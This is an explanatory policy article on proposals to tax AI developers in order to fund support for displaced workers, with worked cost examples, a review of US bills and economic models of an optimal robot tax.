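# Should AI Developers Be Taxed to Support Workers Displaced by Automation?

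## What the tax would fall on and who would receive the money

A developer levy is a tax or other compulsory charge on AI developers, the companies that train general AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Lawmakers, economists and some AI developers have proposed such levies, often to support displaced workers. Displaced workers are people who lose their jobs because their employers no longer need the work, not because they performed poorly.

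Taxing AI developers to support displaced workers combines three decisions that a legislature can make separately: whom to tax, whom to help, and whether the tax should pay for the help. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, would reform unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of worker training whatever happens with AI, which would help workers without taxing developers. A legislature could also tax AI and spend the money on something other than displaced workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes AI taxes that would pay for government oversight of AI systems, or for better power grids and water systems near data centres.

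A programme for people displaced by AI has to establish why each job disappeared, and Faivre and Cen list distinguishing displacement from ordinary productivity growth among the main measurement problems. Such a programme would also give nothing to a graduate whom no firm hires because a model now does the junior work, since the graduate has not lost a job. A payment to every adult would avoid these tests, but most of the money would go to people who have lost nothing. Proposals aimed at displaced workers usually offer adjustment assistance in the form of income support, retraining, or wage insurance, which covers part of the pay gap when someone takes a lower-paid job.

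Lawmakers could earmark the tax, which means reserving its revenue by law for helping displaced workers. US fuel taxes, for instance, go to the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads. Without an earmark, the revenue from an AI tax would enter the general budget, and lawmakers could spend it on anything. An earmark gives workers a firmer claim to the money, but it also ties the amount of help to how much the tax raises, which has no particular connection to the number of people in need. In a year when layoffs rose and AI companies' sales fell, the money for workers would run short.

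### From robots to AI models

The current debate goes back to February 2017, when Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the news site Quartz that a robot should be taxed at a similar level to the worker it replaces. A factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, for example, pays tax on that income. Under his proposal, as described in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017), the robot's owner or maker would pay the tax, and the money would help retrain factory workers, drivers and cashiers for fields such as health and education. Gates also wanted the tax to slow automation somewhat, and thought it a better answer to public fear than banning some of the machines.

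In 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for EU-wide law on robots, including rules on liability for self-driving cars, but rejected a tax on robot owners to fund support or retraining for workers who lost their jobs (Insurance Journal, 2017). Mady Delvaux, the Socialist member from Luxembourg who had led work on the report, complained that liberal and conservative groups had ignored possible harm to the job market (EU Reporter, 2017). The resolution was only a recommendation to the European Commission. South Korea came closer to a robot tax by cutting its tax credit for investment in automation.

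By 2025 and 2026, the target of proposals had moved from robots to AI models. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund that technology firms would pay into. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would hold half the shares in large AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres.

A tax on AI could be collected from far fewer companies than a tax on robots. Employers buy robots and keep them in their factories, whereas thousands of employers rent the same few AI models from a handful of developers. The thing to be taxed is no easier to define, though. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, asking, "What counts as one robot?" He had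 the same doubt about tokens, the small pieces of data, often words or parts of words, that language models read and write.

### One job, five links

A hypothetical example shows where a government could collect the tax. An insurer employs 40 claims handlers at $60,000 a year each. It subscribes to an AI model for $600,000 a year and dismisses 20 of the handlers, which saves $1.2 million a year in wages.

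The AI supply chain starts with chip makers such as Nvidia, which sell the processors that AI runs on. A government could charge a tariff on chip imports, a fee on exports, or a tax on purchases.

The buyer is often a cloud operator such as Microsoft or Amazon, which installs the chips in a data centre and rents out computing time. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, so a chip tax would soon raise the cloud operator's costs. At this stage the government could also tax the building, the electricity and water, or the cloud operator's sales. Electricity is easy to tax because utilities already meter it, but a meter cannot separate the power used to run an AI model from the power used to run a film-streaming service.

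The next company in the chain is the AI developer, which rents computing time, trains the model and sells access to the insurer. A tax could fall on the developer's revenue, its profit, its shares or the tokens that its models process. The developer spends much of its revenue on computing. Tully reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. If the same ratio held for the insurer's $600,000 subscription, about $290,000 would go to cloud operators and other suppliers of computing. A 3 per cent tax on the developer's revenue, for example, would raise $18,000 from this subscription.

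The employer is the only company in the chain that decides to dismiss anyone. A government could charge it for each dismissal or for the software that replaced the staff, or could rely on the existing tax on profits to collect part of the savings. If the insurer kept the whole saving, its profit would rise by about $690,000, including what it saves in payroll taxes, and the ordinary federal corporate income tax of 21 per cent would take about $145,000 of that.

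Until the 20 displaced workers find new jobs, the US government loses about $184,000 a year in payroll taxes, which take 15.3 per cent of wages at this level, half from the employer and half from the worker. It also loses income tax. The $18,000 from the developer comes to $900 for each displaced worker. A real levy would also collect from customers that dismiss nobody, so the fund would have more than $900 to spend per displaced worker, depending on how many such customers there are.

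Some companies operate at several links in the AI supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains its own Gemini models. A tax on purchases of cloud computing would miss the computing Google does in-house, and Faivre and Cen warn that it would encourage other large firms to build their own data centres. A charge per hour of computing that also covered internal use would close this gap. Faivre and Cen also say it is unclear whether a firm that trains someone else's model a little further should count as a "developer".

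The company that pays a tax doesn't necessarily bear its cost. Economists call the final distribution of the burden, after prices and wages have adjusted, the tax's incidence. If the developer responded to the $18,000 tax by charging the insurer $10,000 more, the insurer would bear most of the tax, unless it passed the cost on to policyholders through higher premiums.

### The families of tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists the options without recommending any one of them. Ten fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate. The remaining five are reforms of general taxes. The table follows this list, but it leaves out the taxes on data, most of which are meant to address privacy or advertising more than jobs, and puts shares in a separate row. The last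 column shows the tax base, the quantity on which a government calculates a tax.

| Family | Example | Who sends the payment | Tax base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Electricity tax | Data-centre operator | Kilowatt-hours |
| Chips | Tariff on AI chips | Importer | Value of the chips |
| Developer revenue or tokens | Token tax | AI developer | Tokens processed |
| Shares | Transfer of stock to a public fund | AI developer | Share capital |
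| Employers who automate | Layoff tax | Employer | Workers dismissed |
| General taxes | Value-added tax | Businesses of all kinds | Consumer spending |

The choice of tax base depends on the tax's purpose. One possible aim is to address an externality, a harm or benefit to other people that a decision-maker ignores. A standard example is a data centre that raises its neighbours' electricity bills. Job loss is a less obvious example. Faivre and Cen do not consider the replacement of workers an externality in itself, but they argue that large-scale replacement can produce several: the government loses payroll tax just as more people need support, households spend less, and skills lose their value across many occupations at once.

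A corrective tax is a tax equal to the ignored cost. It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in 1920. Suppose that each dismissal at the insurer costs other people $10,000 that the insurer ignores. A tax of $10,000 per dismissal would then stop the dismissals that gain the insurer less than that and leave the rest alone. The tax therefore needs to fall on something close to the harm, such as dismissals. Taxes on revenue or profit are poorly targeted, because a developer whose model helps nurses keep better notes pays the same rate as one whose model replaces claims handlers.

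If the aim is to share the gains from AI, it makes more sense to tax the income from AI more directly, and the link to any particular layoff matters less. This aim conflicts with discouraging automation when the revenue has to support displaced workers. A corrective tax raises less money when it persuades employers not to automate, so steady revenue probably means that it has persuaded few of them.

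### Why so many proposals avoid profit

The federal government already taxes corporate profit, which seems the natural base for sharing gains, but a company without profit owes no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, are unprofitable and therefore pay none. All three have revenue, and their models process enormous numbers of tokens, so a tax on either revenue or tokens would raise money at once.

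*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) put the company's operating loss for that quarter at more than $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter.

Anthropic is closer to breaking even. In *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus shows an operating profit of $974 million from April to June, then an operating loss of $567 million from July to September. The $66.3 billion net loss is mostly an accounting entry, because Anthropic owes some investors notes that can turn into shares, and those notes became far more valuable as the company did. Tax returns follow different rules, so these figures don't show how much tax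 Anthropic owes. But Anthropic has made a net loss every year since its founding, and federal law lets a company use past losses to offset most of its later profit, so its first profitable year would probably bring the government little tax.

The argument does not apply to every company that trains models. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, make large profits, but tax breaks reduce what they owe. By Ramzanali's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Alphabet's effective tax rate was 7.9 per cent and Meta's was 3.6 per cent, compared with the statutory rate of 21 per cent. A government could raise more from these companies by narrowing the breaks, without a new tax on AI.

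A revenue tax has its own drawback, because companies owe it regardless of their expenses. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and, by its own adjusted measure, an operating profit of $1.62 billion. A 3 per cent revenue tax would have come to about $490 million. If Anthropic could not have raised its prices, the tax would have taken 30 per cent of that profit. OpenAI would have owed $300 million for a quarter in which it lost more than thirty times that amount.

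Many economists would rather tax economic rent, which is any profit above the normal return. The normal return is the profit investors need before they will fund a project. If investors need $8 million a year from a $100 million data centre and it earns $20 million, the rent is $12 million. A tax that took half the rent would leave them with $14 million, so they would still build it.

Developers that lose money have no rent to tax yet, but their investors expect large rents later. Tully reports that in October 2026 Anthropic was heading for a stock-market value of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion. A tax payable in shares would give the public part of that expected profit in advance, but the public would also bear part of the loss if the profit never came.

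## The case for charging AI developers

Most of the politicians who want to charge AI developers would rather not wait for AI companies to become profitable. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, writes in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that his tax would raise money even if employers laid off workers before then. Supporters of charging developers make four main arguments, and each depends on different facts about AI and the economy.

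### Those who gain should pay

Casar wants the tax to fall on "the companies that stand to make billions of dollars by laying people off". Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a tax law professor, made a similar case to Tax Notes, a tax news publisher, arguing that a handful of AI companies and their investors are accumulating vast wealth while displacing workers and creators. If one group gains from another's loss, the winners should compensate the losers, and they can afford to.

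This argument justifies a levy on developers only if developers are the winners. In the example, the insurer that replaces 20 claims handlers gains about $690,000 a year, more than twice the roughly $310,000 the developer keeps after paying for computing. The developer still has to pay its staff and train its next model out of that $310,000. If other insurers automated too and then competed on price, much of the gain would go to policyholders as lower premiums.

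A developer could take more of the gain by raising its price towards the $1.29 million that the insurer saves in wages and payroll taxes, but only if no rival offered a model that handled claims as well for less. Bearer-Friend expects AI to head towards a "winner-take-all scenario" unless something intervenes. OpenAI's continuing losses suggest that the industry hasn't reached that point.

Casar says employers benefit too, because a company that replaces a worker with AI saves payroll tax. Supporters could reply that the tax is easiest to collect from developers, and that employers will pay their share through higher AI prices. But customers that lay off no one would pay the same higher prices.

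### Revenue that rises with AI use

Casar's second argument is that the money would arrive when workers needed it, because revenue would grow if AI use grew quickly and layoffs grew with it. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the same point in the press release that launched his bill, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). She said the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, but can pay for the response if the prediction is right. Congress could therefore adopt the tax as a kind of insurance without first agreeing on how many jobs AI will eliminate.

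This works only if spending on AI rises and falls with displacement. Booth's reasoning assumes that developers can't sell much AI unless it replaces workers, but they might sell a lot to scientists, film studios and small firms for work that nobody did before. Displacement can also continue while spending falls. If competition halved the price of the insurer's subscription, a 3 per cent tax on it would raise $9,000 instead of $18,000, but the same 20 people would be out of work.

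Casar proposes an adjustable rate, modelled on the Universal Service Fund, which charges US telephone providers a fee to subsidise phone service for poor households and resets the fee every quarter to raise what the fund needs. The main weakness of an earmarked tax is that the amount of help depends on AI companies' sales, and an adjustable rate would loosen that link. But it would not build up a reserve before the layoffs came, the way an insurer does before claims. Senator Mark Kelly's bill tries to solve that problem by starting his fund with $30 billion of public money, which the fund would repay over time.

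### Public data and public research

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes AI as a public resource that gets its economic value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code, scientific research and conversations. Ramzanali adds that today's AI builds on decades of government-funded research and development. On this view, a levy is closer to a royalty than a penalty, because companies would be paying the public for material it supplied.

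Supporters of the tax need to explain why it should single out AI developers, since drug companies and internet firms also built on public research and pay ordinary taxes. Supporters can point to the scale of the copying done to train AI, because few other products draw on the work of so many people who received nothing for it.

The argument that AI developers owe the public for the writing used to train their models gives displaced workers no special claim. A displaced claims handler who has never published anything has contributed less to a language model than a novelist whose books were in its training data, and the novelist may still be earning well. A debt to the public supports paying everyone, or perhaps authors. Sanders uses the argument to justify a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies.

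### A tax system that depends on wages

About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, mainly payroll and income taxes. Ramzanali notes that current law taxes capital more lightly. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, revenue could fall while the economy grows. Bloomberg Government cites a worst-case estimate from the Windfall Trust, a non-profit, that labour displacement could cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15 per cent.

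The argument fails if growth makes up the lost revenue, and some economists expect that it would. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a working paper by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who modelled the US budget under several scenarios. AI improved the budget outlook in every scenario, including one in which automation displaces millions of workers and the financial gains go to a wealthy few. It lowered projected federal debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. A healthier budget doesn't itself give displaced workers any money, but it weakens the claim that the government will need a new tax to replace lost revenue. If revenue did fall, Congress could raise general taxes on profits or capital gains instead of charging developers.

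Casar argues more narrowly that the government taxes wages but not AI, so employers get a tax break when they automate. The insurer's share of payroll tax on the 20 claims handlers' wages is $91,800 a year, and it owes no similar tax on its AI subscription. If the developer passed on all of a 3 per cent levy, the insurer would pay $18,000, about a fifth of the difference.

The Tax Foundation denies that the tax code favours automation. It points out that firms can deduct the full cost of wages, whereas they have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. This is a good argument about robots and data centres, but a weaker one about software subscriptions, which firms such as insurers can deduct as an ordinary expense in the same year, just as they deduct wages.

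### The plans on offer

Several politicians have turned these arguments into plans, though not all the plans would charge developers. Warren and Senator Ron Wyden would charge data centre operators, many of which are cloud companies.

| Sponsor | Who pays | Tax base and rate | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Firms that develop or sell access to large AI models | 2% of token value or 3% of AI sales, whichever is more; both rise with unemployment | People hired into grant-funded jobs |
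| Kelly | The largest technology companies | Digital advertising revenue, AI usage and excess profits | Unemployed people, trainees and small businesses |
| Schatz | AI companies | Revenue, at progressive rates | Displaced workers |
| Wyden | Data-centre operators | Gross receipts; rate not set | People harmed by AI's effect on the economy |
| Warren | Data-centre operators | Energy use | The public, through health care, education and jobs |
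| Steyer | Large technology companies | A fraction of a cent per unit of data | Californians, including those who lose jobs to AI |

Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced his bill in September 2026. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of previous wages for 26 weeks. One of the claims handlers, on $60,000 a year, would receive at least $22,500 over that period. The fund would also pay to help people move into jobs that rely on human judgement, trust or physical presence.

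Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, favours a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Companies couldn't subtract the tax when working out their taxable profit. The money would fund retraining for workers, with a living stipend and health benefits while they trained, and help state and local governments employ them.

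Wyden's August 2026 white paper proposes taxing data-centre operators' gross receipts and ending several tax breaks for data centres, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Wyden asked the public how to spend the revenue but said direct aid to people harmed by AI's economic effects should be a priority. The Tax Foundation notes that the plan leaves the rate undefined and exempts small data centres and corporate IT departments.

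Warren has the broadest aims. In a May 2026 article for *Time*, which Common Dreams quotes, the Massachusetts senator tied AI taxes to universal health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance. She would also tax large fortunes, so AI companies would cover only part of the cost.

Two other plans came from election campaigns. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend", a payment to the public from the gains of AI. Tom Steyer, a billionaire former hedge fund manager who ran for governor of California, proposed a token tax in May 2026. Common Dreams reports that the revenue would go into a state wealth fund, with part of it set aside to give people displaced by AI jobs in health care, housing construction and energy.

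Steyer's proposed tax of a "fraction of a cent" per unit of data would have to be very small. If a developer charged $10 for a million tokens, a tax of one hundredth of a cent per token would add $100 to the price. Casar's proposal avoids this problem by taxing a percentage of the tokens' value.

### How the Casar bill would work

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on 6 August 2026 with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, describes how the bill would work.

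The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, which people can adapt to many tasks. A firm that trains someone else's model further could therefore owe the tax. Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different rule because their developers may sell nothing. Casar's office says that a company would pay the tax if it used such a model to cut workforce costs.

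Each year a company would owe either 2 per cent of the fair market value of all the tokens its models processed, or 3 per cent of the total of what customers paid for its AI services and certain transactions with related companies, whichever is larger. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar told the *New York Times* that the second measure would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

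If the insurer's $600,000 subscription matched the market value of its tokens, the token calculation would give $12,000 and the other calculation $18,000, so the developer would owe the larger amount, $18,000. If the developer instead sold the insurer $1 million worth of tokens for $600,000 to win its business, the token calculation would give $20,000, and the developer would owe that. The token measure matters most for companies that sell AI below market value or give it away.

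Both rates depend on U-4, an official unemployment rate that includes people who have stopped looking because they believe no jobs are available. They are 2 and 3 per cent while U-4 is at or below 5 per cent, and they increase when it is higher. U-4 also rises in recessions that have nothing to do with AI, so developers would pay higher rates for layoffs they didn't cause, probably while their own sales were down.

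All the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The name recalls the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. The new agency would award competitive grants to state and local governments, tribes, schools and non-profit groups, which would do the hiring. The jobs would cover 17 areas of public interest, such as child care, housing and infrastructure, and would have to:

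- provide at least 30 hours of work a week
- come with health insurance comparable to that of federal employees
- offer at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave
- consist mainly of duties that a human being performs.

Up to a fifth of the fund each year could go to training. Casar thinks training alone would be futile during mass unemployment and compares it to giving *Titanic* passengers swimming lessons. He also rejects a small basic income because he believes Americans want to work. Ramzanali endorsed the idea of a jobs programme at the bill's launch.

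PRIA's summary mentions no test of why an applicant is out of work. Without one, the agency would not have to prove that AI eliminated a particular job. But a displaced claims handler would have no priority over anyone else, and the nearest grant might pay for construction workers.

Casar accepts that the tax may slow AI adoption and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. Republican Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, considers the slowdown the main objection to the tax. He told Roll Call (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026) that taxing AI would slow its development in America and send it elsewhere. Casar replies that he has no interest in a race with China that leaves workers in both countries worse off.

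### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both the House and the Senate, as Franzen reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed will still lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so Casar and Kelly would have to reintroduce theirs. Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors in September. Wyden may be in the strongest position, because he is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax bills, and would normally become its chair.

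An AI tax does not appear to be an early priority for congressional Democrats. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) lists planned bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm, but no tax to support displaced workers. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and could veto any of these bills.

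Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. *Dems Put Wealth Taxes on the Agenda* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) counted 253 Democratic seats two days after the election, with 27 races undecided. Even if Democrats won all 27, they would need ten Republican votes. A few Republicans may be open to taxing AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told Roll Call that the push to do so was "not bad".

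Polls suggest that AI taxes are popular. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey in which 64 per cent of registered voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey for Working Families Power, a progressive advocacy group, 69 per cent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers.

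Neither figure measures support for a levy on AI developers alone. The October question combined AI with big technology companies in general, and the June question was about employers who replace workers, not AI developers. Support may also shrink during a campaign. In California, a one-off 5 per cent tax on billionaires' wealth had only 45 per cent of the vote with 60 per cent of ballots counted, after opponents ran a $300 million campaign.

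### What Gates and the AI companies have offered

Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Bill Gates took up the subject again in August 2026 and now wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots, because the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He also warned that many jobs will disappear forever, and that the government will need other revenue if fewer people work and pay income tax.

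Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would be among those paying. In a June 2026 essay, he proposed better data on displacement and incentives for firms to keep people employed. If AI reduced the demand for labour more permanently, he would add support such as a universal basic income. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reports that Amodei suggested funding this support with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Amodei gave no rate, and "relevant companies" could mean developers, cloud operators or every firm that automates.

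Anthropic published a policy framework the same day, with responses for unemployment of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an "unprecedented" level. Basic income and shared ownership of companies appear only at the last level. Unemployment was then 4.3 per cent, below all three levels. Casar's tax, by contrast, would start while unemployment is low.

The company also committed $200 million to a fund for research on economic policy, including trials of promising programmes, and $150 million to a fellowship for early-career professionals. The $350 million total is about what a 3 per cent tax on Anthropic's revenue would have raised in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the money will not go directly to displaced workers.

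A vague proposal has advantages for an AI company. It costs nothing until Congress fills in the details, and Anthropic made this one while preparing to sell shares to the public, when its reputation mattered a great deal. A higher capital gains tax would spread the cost across investors in every industry. Amodei has made the strategic argument openly, telling billionaires in a January 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call that if they didn't support a good version of a tax on extreme wealth, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

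There is also evidence that Amodei means it. He made the moral case for higher taxes in January, months before Casar's bill existed, and a higher capital gains tax would cost Anthropic's founders and early employees a lot of money once they could sell their shares. The Tax Foundation notes that two economists argued for taxes on token generation at a symposium Anthropic organised. Amodei's warnings about unemployment have also helped the people who want to tax his company, since Casar's press release cites those warnings as a reason for the bill.

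This makes it likely that Anthropic would accept higher taxes in a severe crisis, but it is much weaker evidence that the company wants a levy now. Osmonbekov asked both OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes and public-ownership plans before Congress, and neither responded. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said that his company would be willing to pay a 10 per cent token tax.

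## The case for a small, temporary automation tax to protect wages

Bill Gates wanted a robot tax partly to replace the income tax that displaced workers stop paying. Several economists make the case for a similar tax mainly because it would raise the wages of workers who compete with machines, and the revenue hardly matters to their argument. This automation tax, which they usually call a robot tax, applies to the use of any machine or software to do tasks that people did. Most of their estimates put the best rate at a few per cent of the machine's price, and in one well-known model the tax falls to zero within thirty years.

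Economists generally dislike taxes on machines because of the principle of production efficiency, that taxes should not change how firms produce goods. A government that could identify everyone who lost from automation could leave machines untaxed, let output grow and compensate the losers with money from the winners. The argument for the tax begins with the fact that governments cannot identify all the losers.

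### What the tax office cannot see

Tax authorities know what people earn, but not what they could earn or how many hours they work. The economist James Mirrlees based his 1971 theory of income tax on this limit. The limit matters for automation because a high earner can choose to earn less and collect help meant for somebody else.

Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers earns $30 an hour and a fraud investigator at the same firm earns $60. Both work 40 hours a week, so they earn $1,200 and $2,400, and both value an hour of free time at $15. The government wants to move as much money as it can from the investigator to the handler, but it must offer the help to anyone who earns $1,200 a week. The investigator could earn that in 20 hours, collect the help and gain 20 free hours worth $300. To keep the investigator working full time, the government has to leave the investigator at least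 $300 a week ahead of the handler. The two earn $3,600 between them, so the government can transfer at most $450, which leaves the investigator with $1,950 and the handler with $1,650.

Suppose software can do an hour of claims handling for $30, so no employer will pay a handler more than that. An automation tax of $1, or 3.3 per cent, raises the cost of the software to $31, and the handler's wage can rise to match. The investigator, whose work goes faster when software processes the claims, becomes slightly less valuable to the firm and earns, say, $59 an hour. The handler now earns $1,240 a week. The investigator would need about 21 hours to earn that, so passing as a handler would save only 19 hours, worth $285. The government can therefore bring the two incomes closer together, to $1,942.50 and $1,657.50.

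The handler ends up $7.50 a week better off because weekly pay rises by $40 while the transfer falls by $32.50, from $450 to $417.50. The example also leaves out the tax revenue and the lost output. The economy will produce less because some firms will now employ a person where untaxed software would have been cheaper. If the two workers together lost more than about $15 a week as a result, the handler would be worse off than with no tax.

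A low rate can pass this test where a high one fails, because a low rate deters only the automation that was barely worth doing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, prove a version of this. If there is no tax to begin with, introducing a tiny one barely reduces output but makes redistribution noticeably easier, so the best rate is above zero. Their proof requires that firms have automated only part of the work, and that the government wants to redistribute so much that high earners would be tempted to pass as low earners.

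### A tax that ends when today's workers retire

Guerreiro and colleagues built a model of the US economy to find the best tax rate. The model has two kinds of work. Machines replace people in routine work and make people in non-routine work more productive. The model's "robots" are any inputs that have both effects, so they include software. People choose one kind of work before their first job and can never switch. They work for 40 years and are retired for 20, while machines keep getting cheaper.

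The economists fitted the model to US wages and occupations from 1987 to 2017. They searched for the combination of income tax and robot tax that would produce the highest total welfare, giving every worker equal weight. The table shows the best robot tax, as a percentage of the robot's price, in their main calculation and in two variations.

| Calculation | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Later |
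|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan starts in 2018, machine costs fall at their past pace | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Plan starts in 2018, machine costs fall as fast as computer prices did | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Plan starts in 1988 | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0 |

For comparison, they estimate that existing US taxes on equipment and software were equivalent to a robot tax of 1.8 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. The exact rates are sensitive to the model's details. An August 2020 draft by Guerreiro and colleagues gave rates of 7, 3 and 1 per cent for the same three decades, but the rate falls to zero in both versions.

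The tax falls because the government treats two groups of workers differently. People who were already working in 2018 chose their occupation long ago. Generous help for the routine workers among them can't draw anyone into routine work, so the government redistributes a lot, and the robot tax makes that easier. Young people are still choosing an occupation, and generous support for routine workers would lead more of them into routine work just as machines were making it less valuable.

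The best plan therefore gives future routine workers much less help, to push young people towards non-routine skills. In the first decade, 88 per cent of new workers choose non-routine work under this plan, compared with 71 per cent under the existing tax system. The help for younger routine workers is so modest that no high earner would cut their hours to collect it. By the fourth decade the last of the older workers have retired. A robot tax would then lower output without discouraging anyone from cutting their hours, so its rate is zero.

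When machines get cheaper faster, the tax phases out sooner. It is slightly higher in the first decade because routine wages fall further. By the second decade, however, machines are so cheap that discouraging their use wastes a great deal of output, and routine workers work few hours anyway. The tax reaches zero even though non-routine workers earn about five times as much per hour as routine workers by the third decade. If AI gets cheaper as quickly as computers did, this argument supports a tax for about ten years.

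A government would find it hard to keep to such a plan. In 2048 the workforce will include people who chose routine work in the 2020s and 2030s, knowing they would get little help. By then it will be too late for them to choose again, so helping them will seem harmless, and a new robot tax will look as sensible as the first did. But if young people expect that help, more of them will choose routine work. The economists estimate that the share of young people choosing non-routine skills would drop by almost 40 percentage points if they could count on the treatment that would be best in a world where nobody chose their skills.

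The table contains an example of the problem. A government that adopted the best plan in 1988 would have promised to stop taxing robots in 2018, but one that made a fresh calculation in 2018 would have wanted a 5.1 per cent tax. Part of the difference exists because no government followed the 1988 plan, so too many people were in routine work 30 years later. The rest comes from the temptation to break the promise. Congress could write an end date into an automation tax, but a later Congress could extend it for reasons that would seem just as good.

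The tax's decline also depends on people being able to choose their skills. When Guerreiro and colleagues removed that choice, the best tax was higher and faded only gradually, without reaching zero on any particular date. Slavík and Yazici found in 2014 that a government should tax equipment more heavily than buildings, because equipment helps high-skilled workers and replaces low-skilled ones. In their model, where people cannot choose their skills and technology does not improve, the tax rises over time. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that if machines in that model kept improving, the workers they replaced would eventually stop working, and the reason for the tax would disappear.

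Compared with the best income tax alone, adding the robot tax is worth as much as a 0.21 per cent increase in everyone's consumption, or $105 a year for someone who spends $50,000. But routine workers already in the workforce gain up to 2.2 per cent, or $1,100 on the same spending, while non-routine workers of the same generations lose about as much. Whether the tax is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how much a government cares about older routine workers who can't retrain.

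### Calculating the tax from wages

A model with two occupations and a single career choice leaves out a lot. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, tried to find the best tax with fewer assumptions about how machines and people work together. Their formula relies on evidence of how robots change wages across the whole range of pay, without needing to explain why. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

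t = ∫ τ(z) × [x(z) / S] × [εH / (1 + εM)] × g(z) dz

Here t is the tax on robots as a share of their price, and z is a worker's rank from the lowest paid to the highest. At each rank, τ(z) is the income tax rate on the last dollar earned and x(z) is earnings. S is total spending on robots. The two ε terms measure how much more people work when their pay rises. εM includes the effect of feeling richer, which εH leaves out. The last term, g(z), is the percentage by which the wage gap between neighbouring ranks widens when the number of robots increases by 1 per cent. The integral sign means adding up over all ranks.

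Suppose firms install some extra robots and wage gaps widen. The government then adjusts the income tax so that people at every rank are exactly as well off as before. But the wider gaps make it more tempting for people to earn less than they could, so they work less and the government collects less income tax. The firms that bought the robots ignore this loss. The best robot tax therefore equals the income tax lost for each extra dollar spent on robots, so it is a kind of corrective tax.

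Nobody's welfare changes in this thought experiment, so the formula can be used without judging how much equality is worth. The government has already revealed its view on that through its income tax rates. If those rates were zero, the formula would give a robot tax of zero.

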